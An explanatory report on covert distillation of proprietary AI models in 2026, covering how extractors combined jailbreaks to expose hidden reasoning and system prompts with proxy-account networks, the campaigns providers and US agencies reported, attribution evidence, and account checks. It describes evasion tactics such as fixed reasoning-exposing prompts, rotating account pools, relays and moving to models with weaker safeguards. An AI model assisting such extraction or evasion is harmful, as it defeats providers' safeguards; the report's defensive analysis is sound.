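# Jailbreaks and Proxy Accounts in the Extraction of Proprietary AI Model Behaviour, and the Defences Against Them

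## What is being extracted, and why it takes both jailbreaks and many accounts

Developers of AI models often train a new model on answers from an existing one. Some covertly collect these answers from a rival's model without the rival's agreement, and in 2026 several American AI companies and the US government reported that this was happening on a very large scale. The collectors rely on jailbreaks and proxy networks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its developer trained or instructed it to withhold. A proxy network is a service that holds many accounts with a provider and passes other people's requests through them.

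### What an account sees

The companies behind the strongest models mostly run them on their own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers never hold a copy. Customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). One request and its answer make one exchange. To open an account, a customer accepts terms of service and provides a payment method. The provider usually limits how much the account can send in a given time.

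The provider keeps a good deal, including its most valuable secret, the weights, which are the numbers set during training that make up the model. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). A thief can't obtain them by questioning the model and has to get into the company's systems.

Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes at far greater length than the answer itself. Providers also commonly hide these steps or show only a summary of them, which makes them protected reasoning. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells its customers that the reasoning text they see is a summary and never the raw version. Each block of reasoning comes with an encrypted copy of the full text, which only the provider's systems can read. The customer's software sends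 this copy back unchanged as the conversation continues.

System prompts are a smaller secret. A business that builds a product on a hosted model usually gives the model standing instructions, which the product's users do not see.

Some would-be customers cannot get an account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national security reasons.

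### How distillation works

People who collect a model's output in bulk mostly want it for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a small model that can solve school physics problems. The developer writes fifty thousand problems and sends each to a large model. One problem is to find how far a car travels while slowing evenly from 20 metres per second to a stop in 5 seconds. The teacher replies that the average speed is 10 metres per second, so the car travels 50 metres. The problem and the reply make one training pair.

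The developer then gives the student the problem and adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's reply becomes more probable, word by word. If *x* is the problem and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the words of the reply, training reduces the quantity

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each next word. With enough pairs, the student can solve problems that nobody ever put to the teacher. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the calculation, which is why Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. It supplies training data. The student's developer still needs chips, a base model and the skill to train it, though it can shorten or skip some stages of the work.

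Toner traces the technique to Google researchers who applied it to image and speech recognition in 2015. In the original form, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. A rating of 90% dog, 9% wolf and almost 0% car carries more information than the label "dog". A developer can still use this method to distil its own model. But outsiders often have only the teacher's outputs, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

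Copying models through an API is older than today's language models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) recovered simple commercial classifiers almost exactly. A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 suitable queries that return precise probabilities give enough equations to solve for them. This method doesn't work on text from a model with billions of weights, so extractors today settle for a student model that behaves like the teacher model.

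Much distillation is legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights, and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Academics also distil commercial models, which Toner describes as largely accepted as long as the result does not compete with the provider's products.

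In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that providers' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing language models from API output, but that providers have rarely enforced the rule. He cites the court testimony of Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

Adversarial distillation is distillation from another developer's model without permission, usually covert and at scale. Lambert dislikes the common phrase "distillation attack" because he thinks the wrong lies in jailbreaking and API abuse, and that the phrase gives a bad name to a method most of the field depends on. His objection does not cover every case, since a rival that buys plain answers under its own name and trains a competitor on them breaks its contract without jailbreaking anything. But it is a sound guide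 for defenders, because a physics problem sent by a teacher looks the same as one sent by a rival developer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

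### What the extractor wants from the model

Ordinary answers are the easiest outputs to collect, and they are useful for training a student model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend in part on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has to train on them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study that took what users normally see (final answers, summaries of reasoning and the model's use of tools) as the baseline for distillation, then measured how much more a student learned from the hidden reasoning. Extractors may also want training questions, and Anthropic says some campaigns use the model to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for the student to practise on.

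Protected reasoning is scarcer. It would add little on the braking problem, because the reply already contains the whole argument. On a hard problem, though, the reply may be only a number and a few lines of justification, while the hidden reasoning shows which methods the model tried, where it went wrong and how it checked the result. OpenAI considers these traces especially valuable as training data because they can contain information missing from the answer.

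People can also collect a substitute for the original reasoning trace. Anthropic has reported prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may not match the model's original reasoning, but it can still be used to train a student model. Because it appears in the visible output, even a provider that hides the original trace perfectly has to look for the requests themselves.

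The model's judgements are used in a different stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second model, called a reward model. In the physics example, the student would try the braking problem eight times and the large model would mark each attempt against a list of criteria. Unlike a worked answer for the student to imitate, these marks are based on the student's own mistakes. Anthropic says one campaign used Claude this way. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an extractor may ask for the full explanation behind a grade, which reveals how the model recognises errors and weighs one quality against another. Many honest customers also use a strong model to grade another model's output, so an extractor's grading requests are no easier to distinguish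 from legitimate ones than its physics problems are.

Providers have a commercial reason to resist extraction, and they also cite safety. A student model can learn a skill from a teacher model without acquiring the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI gives the example of a student that learns from harmless coding answers and may gain skills that carry over to cyberattacks, including attacks the teacher would refuse to assist.

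Sources disagree about how much a rival gains. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a September advisory, accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but calls it the core of several Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence is limited, because heavy collection shows that somebody thought the answers worth collecting but not how much of the student's ability came from them. Toner judged in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese developers keep pace. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the public record at that time did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN,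 in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*, that China's embassy in Washington responded to the accusation that month by crediting the country's progress to its own effort and to international cooperation.

### Two limits, two tools

That accusation came in a memo of April 23, 2026, signed by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running coordinated campaigns to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as writing that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and jailbreaks "to expose proprietary information". The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he named no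 specific Chinese models and stressed that legitimate distillation has a place in the AI industry.

Kratsios thus described a separate role for each tool. A jailbreak changes what a single answer contains. It can make a model give its reasoning where it would have given a summary, or recite its system prompt. A proxy network changes how many answers someone can collect and who appears to be asking, but not what each answer contains. The memo's sentence mentions only concealment, but the accounts also add capacity and let a customer in a closed region pass for one in an open region. They also keep a campaign running despite bans. Anthropic observed that when it banned one account in such a network, a new one took its place.

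One account with a working jailbreak may be enough to extract a system prompt, since the prompt is a short text and one success reveals it. But collecting a million exchanges as training data would take one account almost three years if the provider allows it 1,000 requests a day. The account is unlikely to last that long, because each jailbreak attempt gives the provider another chance to notice.

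Some simple arithmetic shows how the two tools depend on each other. The figures here are invented for illustration. Let *N* be the number of reasoning traces that the extractor wants, *s* the share of attempts that succeed, and *q* the chance that any one attempt gets the account banned. The extractor needs about *N*/*s* attempts, and an account survives for 1/*q* attempts on average, so the campaign uses up roughly

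*N* × *q* / *s* accounts.

Collecting 100,000 traces takes 2,000 accounts if half the attempts succeed and each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban. One account alone would yield about 50 traces. If the provider hardens the model until only 5% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 20,000 accounts. If the provider also doubles the chance of a ban, the attacker needs 40,000. Hardening the model and raising the chance of a ban multiply each other's effect, and a provider that has neglected one can often gain more by improving it than by perfecting the other.

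An extractor with many accounts but no jailbreak cannot get the protected reasoning or the system prompts, but can still collect everything an ordinary customer sees: answers, summaries, tool use, grades and reasoning written out on request. Most distillation in the industry, permitted or not, uses this kind of material. A model that resisted every jailbreak would still be exposed to it.

A case from July 2026 shows both tools in use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that followed one pattern for extracting protected reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI was not sure that a single actor was behind them all, and said that the attempts did not necessarily succeed. Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The requests averaged about four per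 user, too few for any ordinary cap on volume to catch.

The arithmetic above assumes that a provider discovers accounts one at a time. If it can recognise colluding accounts, which look separate but serve one campaign, a single discovery may remove hundreds of them, and the extractor's costs rise much faster than the formula suggests. Proxy networks are hard to identify this way partly because many of their customers have no interest in distillation. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly reselling access to Claude, with 50,000 transactions on top listings. Requests from buyers like these can go through the same accounts as a campaign's, and Anthropic describes one network that mixed the two to make detection harder.

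## How the reported campaigns worked

Almost all public information about these campaigns comes from the targeted companies and the US government, which have not published the logs behind their accusations. According to their disclosures, some campaigns drew hundreds of exchanges a day from each account and others about two, so a volume limit that would stop one campaign would not affect another.

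### The record from February to September 2026

The first disclosure was Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February and covering the last quarter of 2025. Google had found more than 100,000 related prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that the prompts targeted reasoning in languages other than English, and that Google's systems countered them automatically. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports. *Google's quarterly report on adversarial use of AI for Q4 2025*, by the link blogger skybrian (2026), quotes Google as saying that it frequently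 saw attempts from private-sector entities "all over the world", whereas the later disclosures deal almost entirely with Chinese companies.

On the same day, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V3 and R1 models. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. OpenAI said DeepSeek disguised its methods, and it linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes a passage about code that those employees wrote to access American models.

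Eleven days later Anthropic accused three companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek asked Claude for reasoning, grades and inoffensive replacements for answers on politically sensitive subjects, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted coding, tool use and other agentic skills, which let a model carry out long tasks in many steps. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

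In June Anthropic wrote to senators and White House officials alleging that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba had no comment. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the campaign to between 22 April and 5 June. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Claude to build its new Kimi K3 model. Moonshot denied the accusation.

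The NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly spread requests over direct APIs, cloud providers and resellers, switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one, and checked the answers for signs of countermeasures. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

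Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, is the most detailed disclosure so far and accuses seven Chinese companies. The largest campaign was again Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges from May to July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba's software added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. According to Anthropic, the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

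Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and used new conversations to recover protected reasoning from them. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi, by contrast, answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic started when a free trial of a MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather conversations.

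Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. It also used Claude to clean up captured reasoning for training, a process in which Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges. Zhipu also tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, a stronger model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Stronger safeguards on one model can therefore lead attackers to target a competitor's models or the same provider's older ones.

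The last of these disclosures, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September), describes the July attempts to extract protected reasoning. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

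In the table, a dash marks a missing figure. The last column divides exchanges by accounts and by days.

| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Target | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, 12 Feb | Unnamed | Late 2025 | – | Over 100,000 | Gemini's reasoning | – |
| OpenAI memo, 12 Feb | DeepSeek | – | – | – | OpenAI's and other US models | – |
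| Anthropic, 23 Feb | DeepSeek | – | – | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censored topics | – |
| Same | Moonshot | – | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | Agentic skills, coding, vision | – |
| Same | MiniMax | – | – | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | – |
| Same | All three | – | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | As above | – |
| Anthropic letter, 10 June | Alibaba | 22 Apr–5 June | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | Agentic skills, software | 26 |
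| NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 Sept | Six companies | Since late 2024 | – | Millions | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | – |
| Anthropic, 10 Sept | Alibaba | May–July | Over 3,500 at peak | Over 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus | About 470 |
| Same | Moonshot, in total | May–July | – | Over 23 million | Reasoning, answers | – |
| Same | Moonshot, one relay | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Answers for Kimi users | About 6 |
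| Same | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | – | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus | – |
| Same | Zhipu, cleaning process | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | Reasoning of Claude Opus | About 280 |
| Same | Xiaomi | 20 days, Mar–Apr | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Answers to saved conversations | About 13 |
| OpenAI, 30 Sept | Moonshot, in part | 24–25 July | Over 4,000 users | 16,000 | Protected reasoning | About 2 |

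The totals include only what each provider detected. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 80 times as many in two weeks of July, but some of that rise may come from better detection.

### What the load on each account exposes

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over the 92 days from May to July averaged 1.64 million a day, or about 470 a day for each of the 3,500 accounts.

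This figure is an estimate, because Anthropic's count of 3,500 accounts is for the peak. If all 5,000 accounts were active throughout, the average falls to about 330 exchanges per account a day. On the busiest day, each account carried roughly 860. The June letter implies a much lower rate of 26 a day, although it seems to concern the same campaign and its dates overlap with those in the September report.

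The two documents are probably counting different things. The June letter seems to include every account the campaign had ever used, while the September figure covers those in use at the peak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3,500 accounts were in use on each of the 45 days in the letter. Each of the 25,000 accounts would then have lasted about

3,500 × 45 / 25,000 ≈ 6 days

and carried some 180 exchanges a day while it lasted. The campaign may also have grown. If both documents count the same traffic, at least 122 million exchanges fell in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is 2.2 million a day, against 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers.

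A rate limit applies to the accounts in use, so a provider should set it by the higher figure. The extractor's costs depend on the total number of accounts it has to obtain. Each account yielded about 1,150 exchanges over its life by the June figures, and about 670 by the February figures.

An account making 470 exchanges a day sends a request about every three minutes, day and night. Hardly anyone chats that much, but one legitimate developer can send several hundred requests a day by using a coding agent, a program that has the model work through a software task by itself and sends a new request at every step. A cap low enough to restrict Alibaba's accounts would therefore also restrict paying customers. Repetition is a better sign of extraction, since every request carried the same added prompt and thousands of accounts worked on the same few skills.

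The July requests to OpenAI were more revealing in their content than in their volume. Each followed a pattern for exposing protected reasoning, which an ordinary customer has little reason to use even once. A provider that knows the pattern can search for it. OpenAI's count of users later passed 15,000, and reports differ on why. Johnson describes a rise by 28 July, whereas Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* says that further investigation found the additional users. If Business Today is right, OpenAI's first search may have missed almost three-quarters of the users.

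The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests a day each, and the requests came from real people with their own questions. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, argues that no monitor that reads only the requests can separate relayed requests from ordinary ones when both have the same statistical distribution. Khilar also tested campaigns that spread dataset questions over 50 accounts with ordinary volumes. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of these campaigns, but a monitor that compared accounts with one another caught most of them.

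A relay still leaves traces outside the statistics of the requests, such as the payment methods and network connections that thousands of new accounts in two countries need. Customers can also reveal the relay in what they write, for instance by addressing the model as Kimi. Relaying also means that the extractor sends its customers' secrets to the company whose model it is copying. Anthropic found live passwords from major Chinese companies in the requests from Moonshot, along with surveillance footage from a user it thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

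The relay also carried only a small part of Moonshot's alleged traffic, about 30,000 requests a day. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the company average 250,000 a day. Unless Moonshot ran other relays on a similar scale, most of its traffic did not pass through relays and may have been easier to find. A provider that cannot recognise a relay from its requests may still discover the company behind it through that company's other accounts.

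A developer can obtain a model's outputs without an account of its own, which leaves the provider no activity by that developer to detect. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy network through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax built it to harvest exchanges. That inference is plausible but not conclusive, since a reseller could offer the same models because customers in regions those two companies don't serve want American models.

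Early testing may also give providers warning of a large campaign. One unnamed company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The activity at OpenAI likewise began at low volume on 1 July, more than three weeks before the spikes. A provider that reviews failed attempts could use that time to close the gaps the tests found.

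### How the accusers identified the companies

An accuser has to show that many accounts are connected, and then that a particular company was responsible for them. The published evidence connecting the accounts to each other is stronger than the evidence connecting them to a company.

Anthropic reported that the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Accounts that share all three almost certainly have the same operator, but that operator may be a proxy network. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed all of an account's requests to one company would have been wrong about these accounts.

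A shared prompt links requests sent from different accounts, but neither a shared prompt nor a shared pattern identifies the company behind them. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the fixed prompt let Anthropic treat all the Alibaba activity as a single effort. The same long text is very unlikely to appear in thousands of accounts by chance, but people can copy or buy a prompt that works. OpenAI did not conclude from the common pattern in the July requests that a single actor was behind them.

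Anthropic attributed the campaigns to named companies mainly on the basis of request metadata, such as where a request came from and what software sent it. In February it said that this metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If so, this is the strongest evidence in the record. But readers do not know which details matched or for how many accounts. If only five of several hundred accounts matched, much of the attribution would still be inference, and an employee's account does not by itself show that the employer ordered the collection.

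The September report explains less about how Anthropic identified each company, although it again claims high confidence. Some of its details suggest that the companies' own code was another source of evidence. The report says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training systems, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Engineers who do such work in Claude leave their employer's code in Anthropic's logs, and that code would probably be stronger evidence than a shared payment card. Anthropic has not published any of it.

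Part of the case against MiniMax is Anthropic's comparison of the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can check the plans but not the traffic. A match adds some support to other evidence but would be weak alone, because AI companies release models so often that many campaigns would fall shortly before some company's launch.

Anthropic also said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This should count for more than another signal from Anthropic's logs, because a second company with its own logs can catch Anthropic's mistakes. But outsiders can't tell how independent the partners' conclusions were. The American companies exchange information about suspected distillation, and Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the joint advisory may rest partly on the same material as the company reports. The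 accusers also have interests in the matter; Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on advanced chips and cites the campaigns as an argument for them.

The companies have good reason to withhold their best evidence, since publishing it would show the operators of future campaigns what to hide. Outsiders can still be fairly confident that large, coordinated collection took place, because several providers describe it in detail and their descriptions fit what is known about the market for resold accounts. But outsiders have to rely much more on the accuser's word when judging whether a named company directed a given campaign.

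### The advisory's list of DeepSeek's sources

The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their joint advisory that DeepSeek distilled twelve listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The claim is not accurate as written, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before that period ended.

At most three of the twelve models were available by then. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and the "GPT-4 Mini" on the list may be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. Five more appeared between February and May 2025: Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a "GPT-4 Nano" that is presumably GPT-4.1 nano. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, well outside the agencies' own time window.

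The error is probably due to loose drafting. DeepSeek kept updating both models, with new versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then V3.1 in August and V3.2 towards the end of the year. An advisory that said "the V3 family, up to late 2025" could have listed all twelve models without contradiction. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it weakens a separate argument in the same passage, where the agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is for the original V3, to which nine of the twelve models cannot have contributed.

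Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so the lists seem to record which models' outputs a company used, whether or not it needed deception to get them.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Outsiders have examined the accusation over Kimi K3 more closely than any other. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and it quickly ranked among the world's strongest. Within days, Michael Kratsios of the White House said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between access routes to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

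Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Several researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Some public evidence came from the model's own answers. The Insider describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have got that text in several ways, since Claude's answers are widely available online and vendors sell transcripts.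 Anthropic's later claim about relaying also raises the possibility that some answers on Moonshot's service came from Claude itself. Tests on a downloaded copy of K3 would rule that out.

The official accounts are also hard to reconcile. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated that Moonshot had taken "significant" amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, and it says the vast majority of requests in Moonshot's relay went to Opus. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the agencies' claim about Fable, which is the most specific charge against Moonshot. The agencies may have had other sources, or Anthropic may have left something out.

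OpenAI's September report adds little to the case about K3, although Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop it. The heavy extraction took place on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release, and only the low-volume activity of early July preceded the release. Any reasoning Moonshot obtained on those two days could only have helped a later model. Moonshot's denial concerned K3's origin and came before the September reports, so it does not address the charge that the company passed its customers' requests to Claude.

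## Making accounts harder to get and costlier to lose

The laboratories that Anthropic accused in February got their access from commercial proxy services, which sell to anyone who pays. Because there is a market for accounts, a provider can make extraction more expensive by making accounts harder to open, limiting what new ones can do and closing bad ones sooner. But the same rules apply to honest customers, some of whom buy from the same resellers.

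### Where the accounts come from

In China these resellers are called "transfer stations", according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their customers send requests to the reseller's address and never deal with the provider. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts. It says such networks spread their traffic across its API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude.

Cloud platforms make the developer's job harder because the cloud company signs up the customer and holds the payment details. Aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection, add another layer. Plenty of them are legitimate businesses that document where they send requests, but the three agencies say that others automatically obscure information about the user, which leaves the developer with little idea of how many people are sending requests. Some buyers need no middleman, since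 a team can share one flat-price subscription.

The best independent study of this market is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from CISPA, a German information security centre. It uses the term "shadow API" for a service that sells access to a restricted model through its own accounts, in regions the developer does not serve, without disclosing how it reaches the model. The researchers started with papers at two 2024 AI conferences that had public code, and found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the addresses of these shadow APIs, and repeated the search with each new address until they found no more. They identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review.

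Most of the researchers who wrote the papers work in places such as China, where some of the models are not sold. Zhang and colleagues also mention high prices and payment barriers as reasons for using shadow APIs, and they do not treat such use as misconduct in itself. These customers are mostly scientists who want to run an experiment, but their requests, often long runs of standard test questions, may look a lot like an extractor's.

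The sellers are small and hard to trace. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Eleven services used free, open-source software that manages accounts and automatically retries failed requests. An operator who loses every account can therefore resume business as soon as new ones arrive. Even so, four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

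Anthropic estimated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that customers breaking its terms supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) puts this at between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion for the first nine months of the year. Rival laboratories probably account for part of the sum, but it also covers unauthorised resale in general and customers in countries Anthropic does not serve, such as Russia, as Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* explains. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of it paid for extraction.

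The figure also shows a conflict of interest, because a provider keeps earning from a bad account until it cuts the account off. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

### Whether resellers deliver the model they sell

Zhang and colleagues then audited three of the more popular services. They tested 24 endpoints, each sold as access to a particular model, by sending set questions and comparing the answers with the known response patterns of different models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity test and another three differed substantially from the official model, leaving ten with neither problem. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

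Many of the failures most likely occurred because the reseller substituted a cheaper model. However, the test gives only probabilistic evidence, and an unstable service can also produce odd answers. The result also does not cover the 14 services that were not audited.

A dishonest reseller that substitutes a weaker model is a hazard to extractors, because a student trained on the weaker model's output learns its mistakes. A large company can test what it buys, though. Substitution also means that a reseller's advertised sales may greatly overstate how much of the provider's model output it sells.

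### Checking who the customer is

A provider's first chance to stop an extractor is when the account is opened. It can ask a person for an identity document, and an organisation for its registration and the names of its owners. Ownership matters because Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a region it does not serve. A payment card and an email address don't show who owns a company. Sostav reports that Anthropic tightened its user checks in August and September 2026, and that owners of Russian accounts faced mass blocking in October.

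Verification works best against a person who opens hundreds of accounts under invented names. It works much less well against real people who pass the check and then sell or rent out their accounts, and a shell company with genuine papers can also pass. Attackers can avoid the check entirely through theft. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys among the campaigns' methods. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so whoever steals one gains the access of a customer who has already passed every check.

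Anthropic was strictest with education, research and start-up accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes these as the routes that fraudulent accounts exploited most. They suit impostors because programmes for students and young companies often offer free or discounted use and expect applicants to have no trading history, so an impostor with a new website is hard to tell from a real founder.

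Stricter checks on these programmes take away some of the cheapest accounts, but they also burden the applicants who find it hardest to prove who they are. A student at a small university may wait weeks for an approval that a large firm gets in a day. The checks also won't catch a genuine student who lends the account to somebody else.

### Limiting new accounts and watching for heavy use

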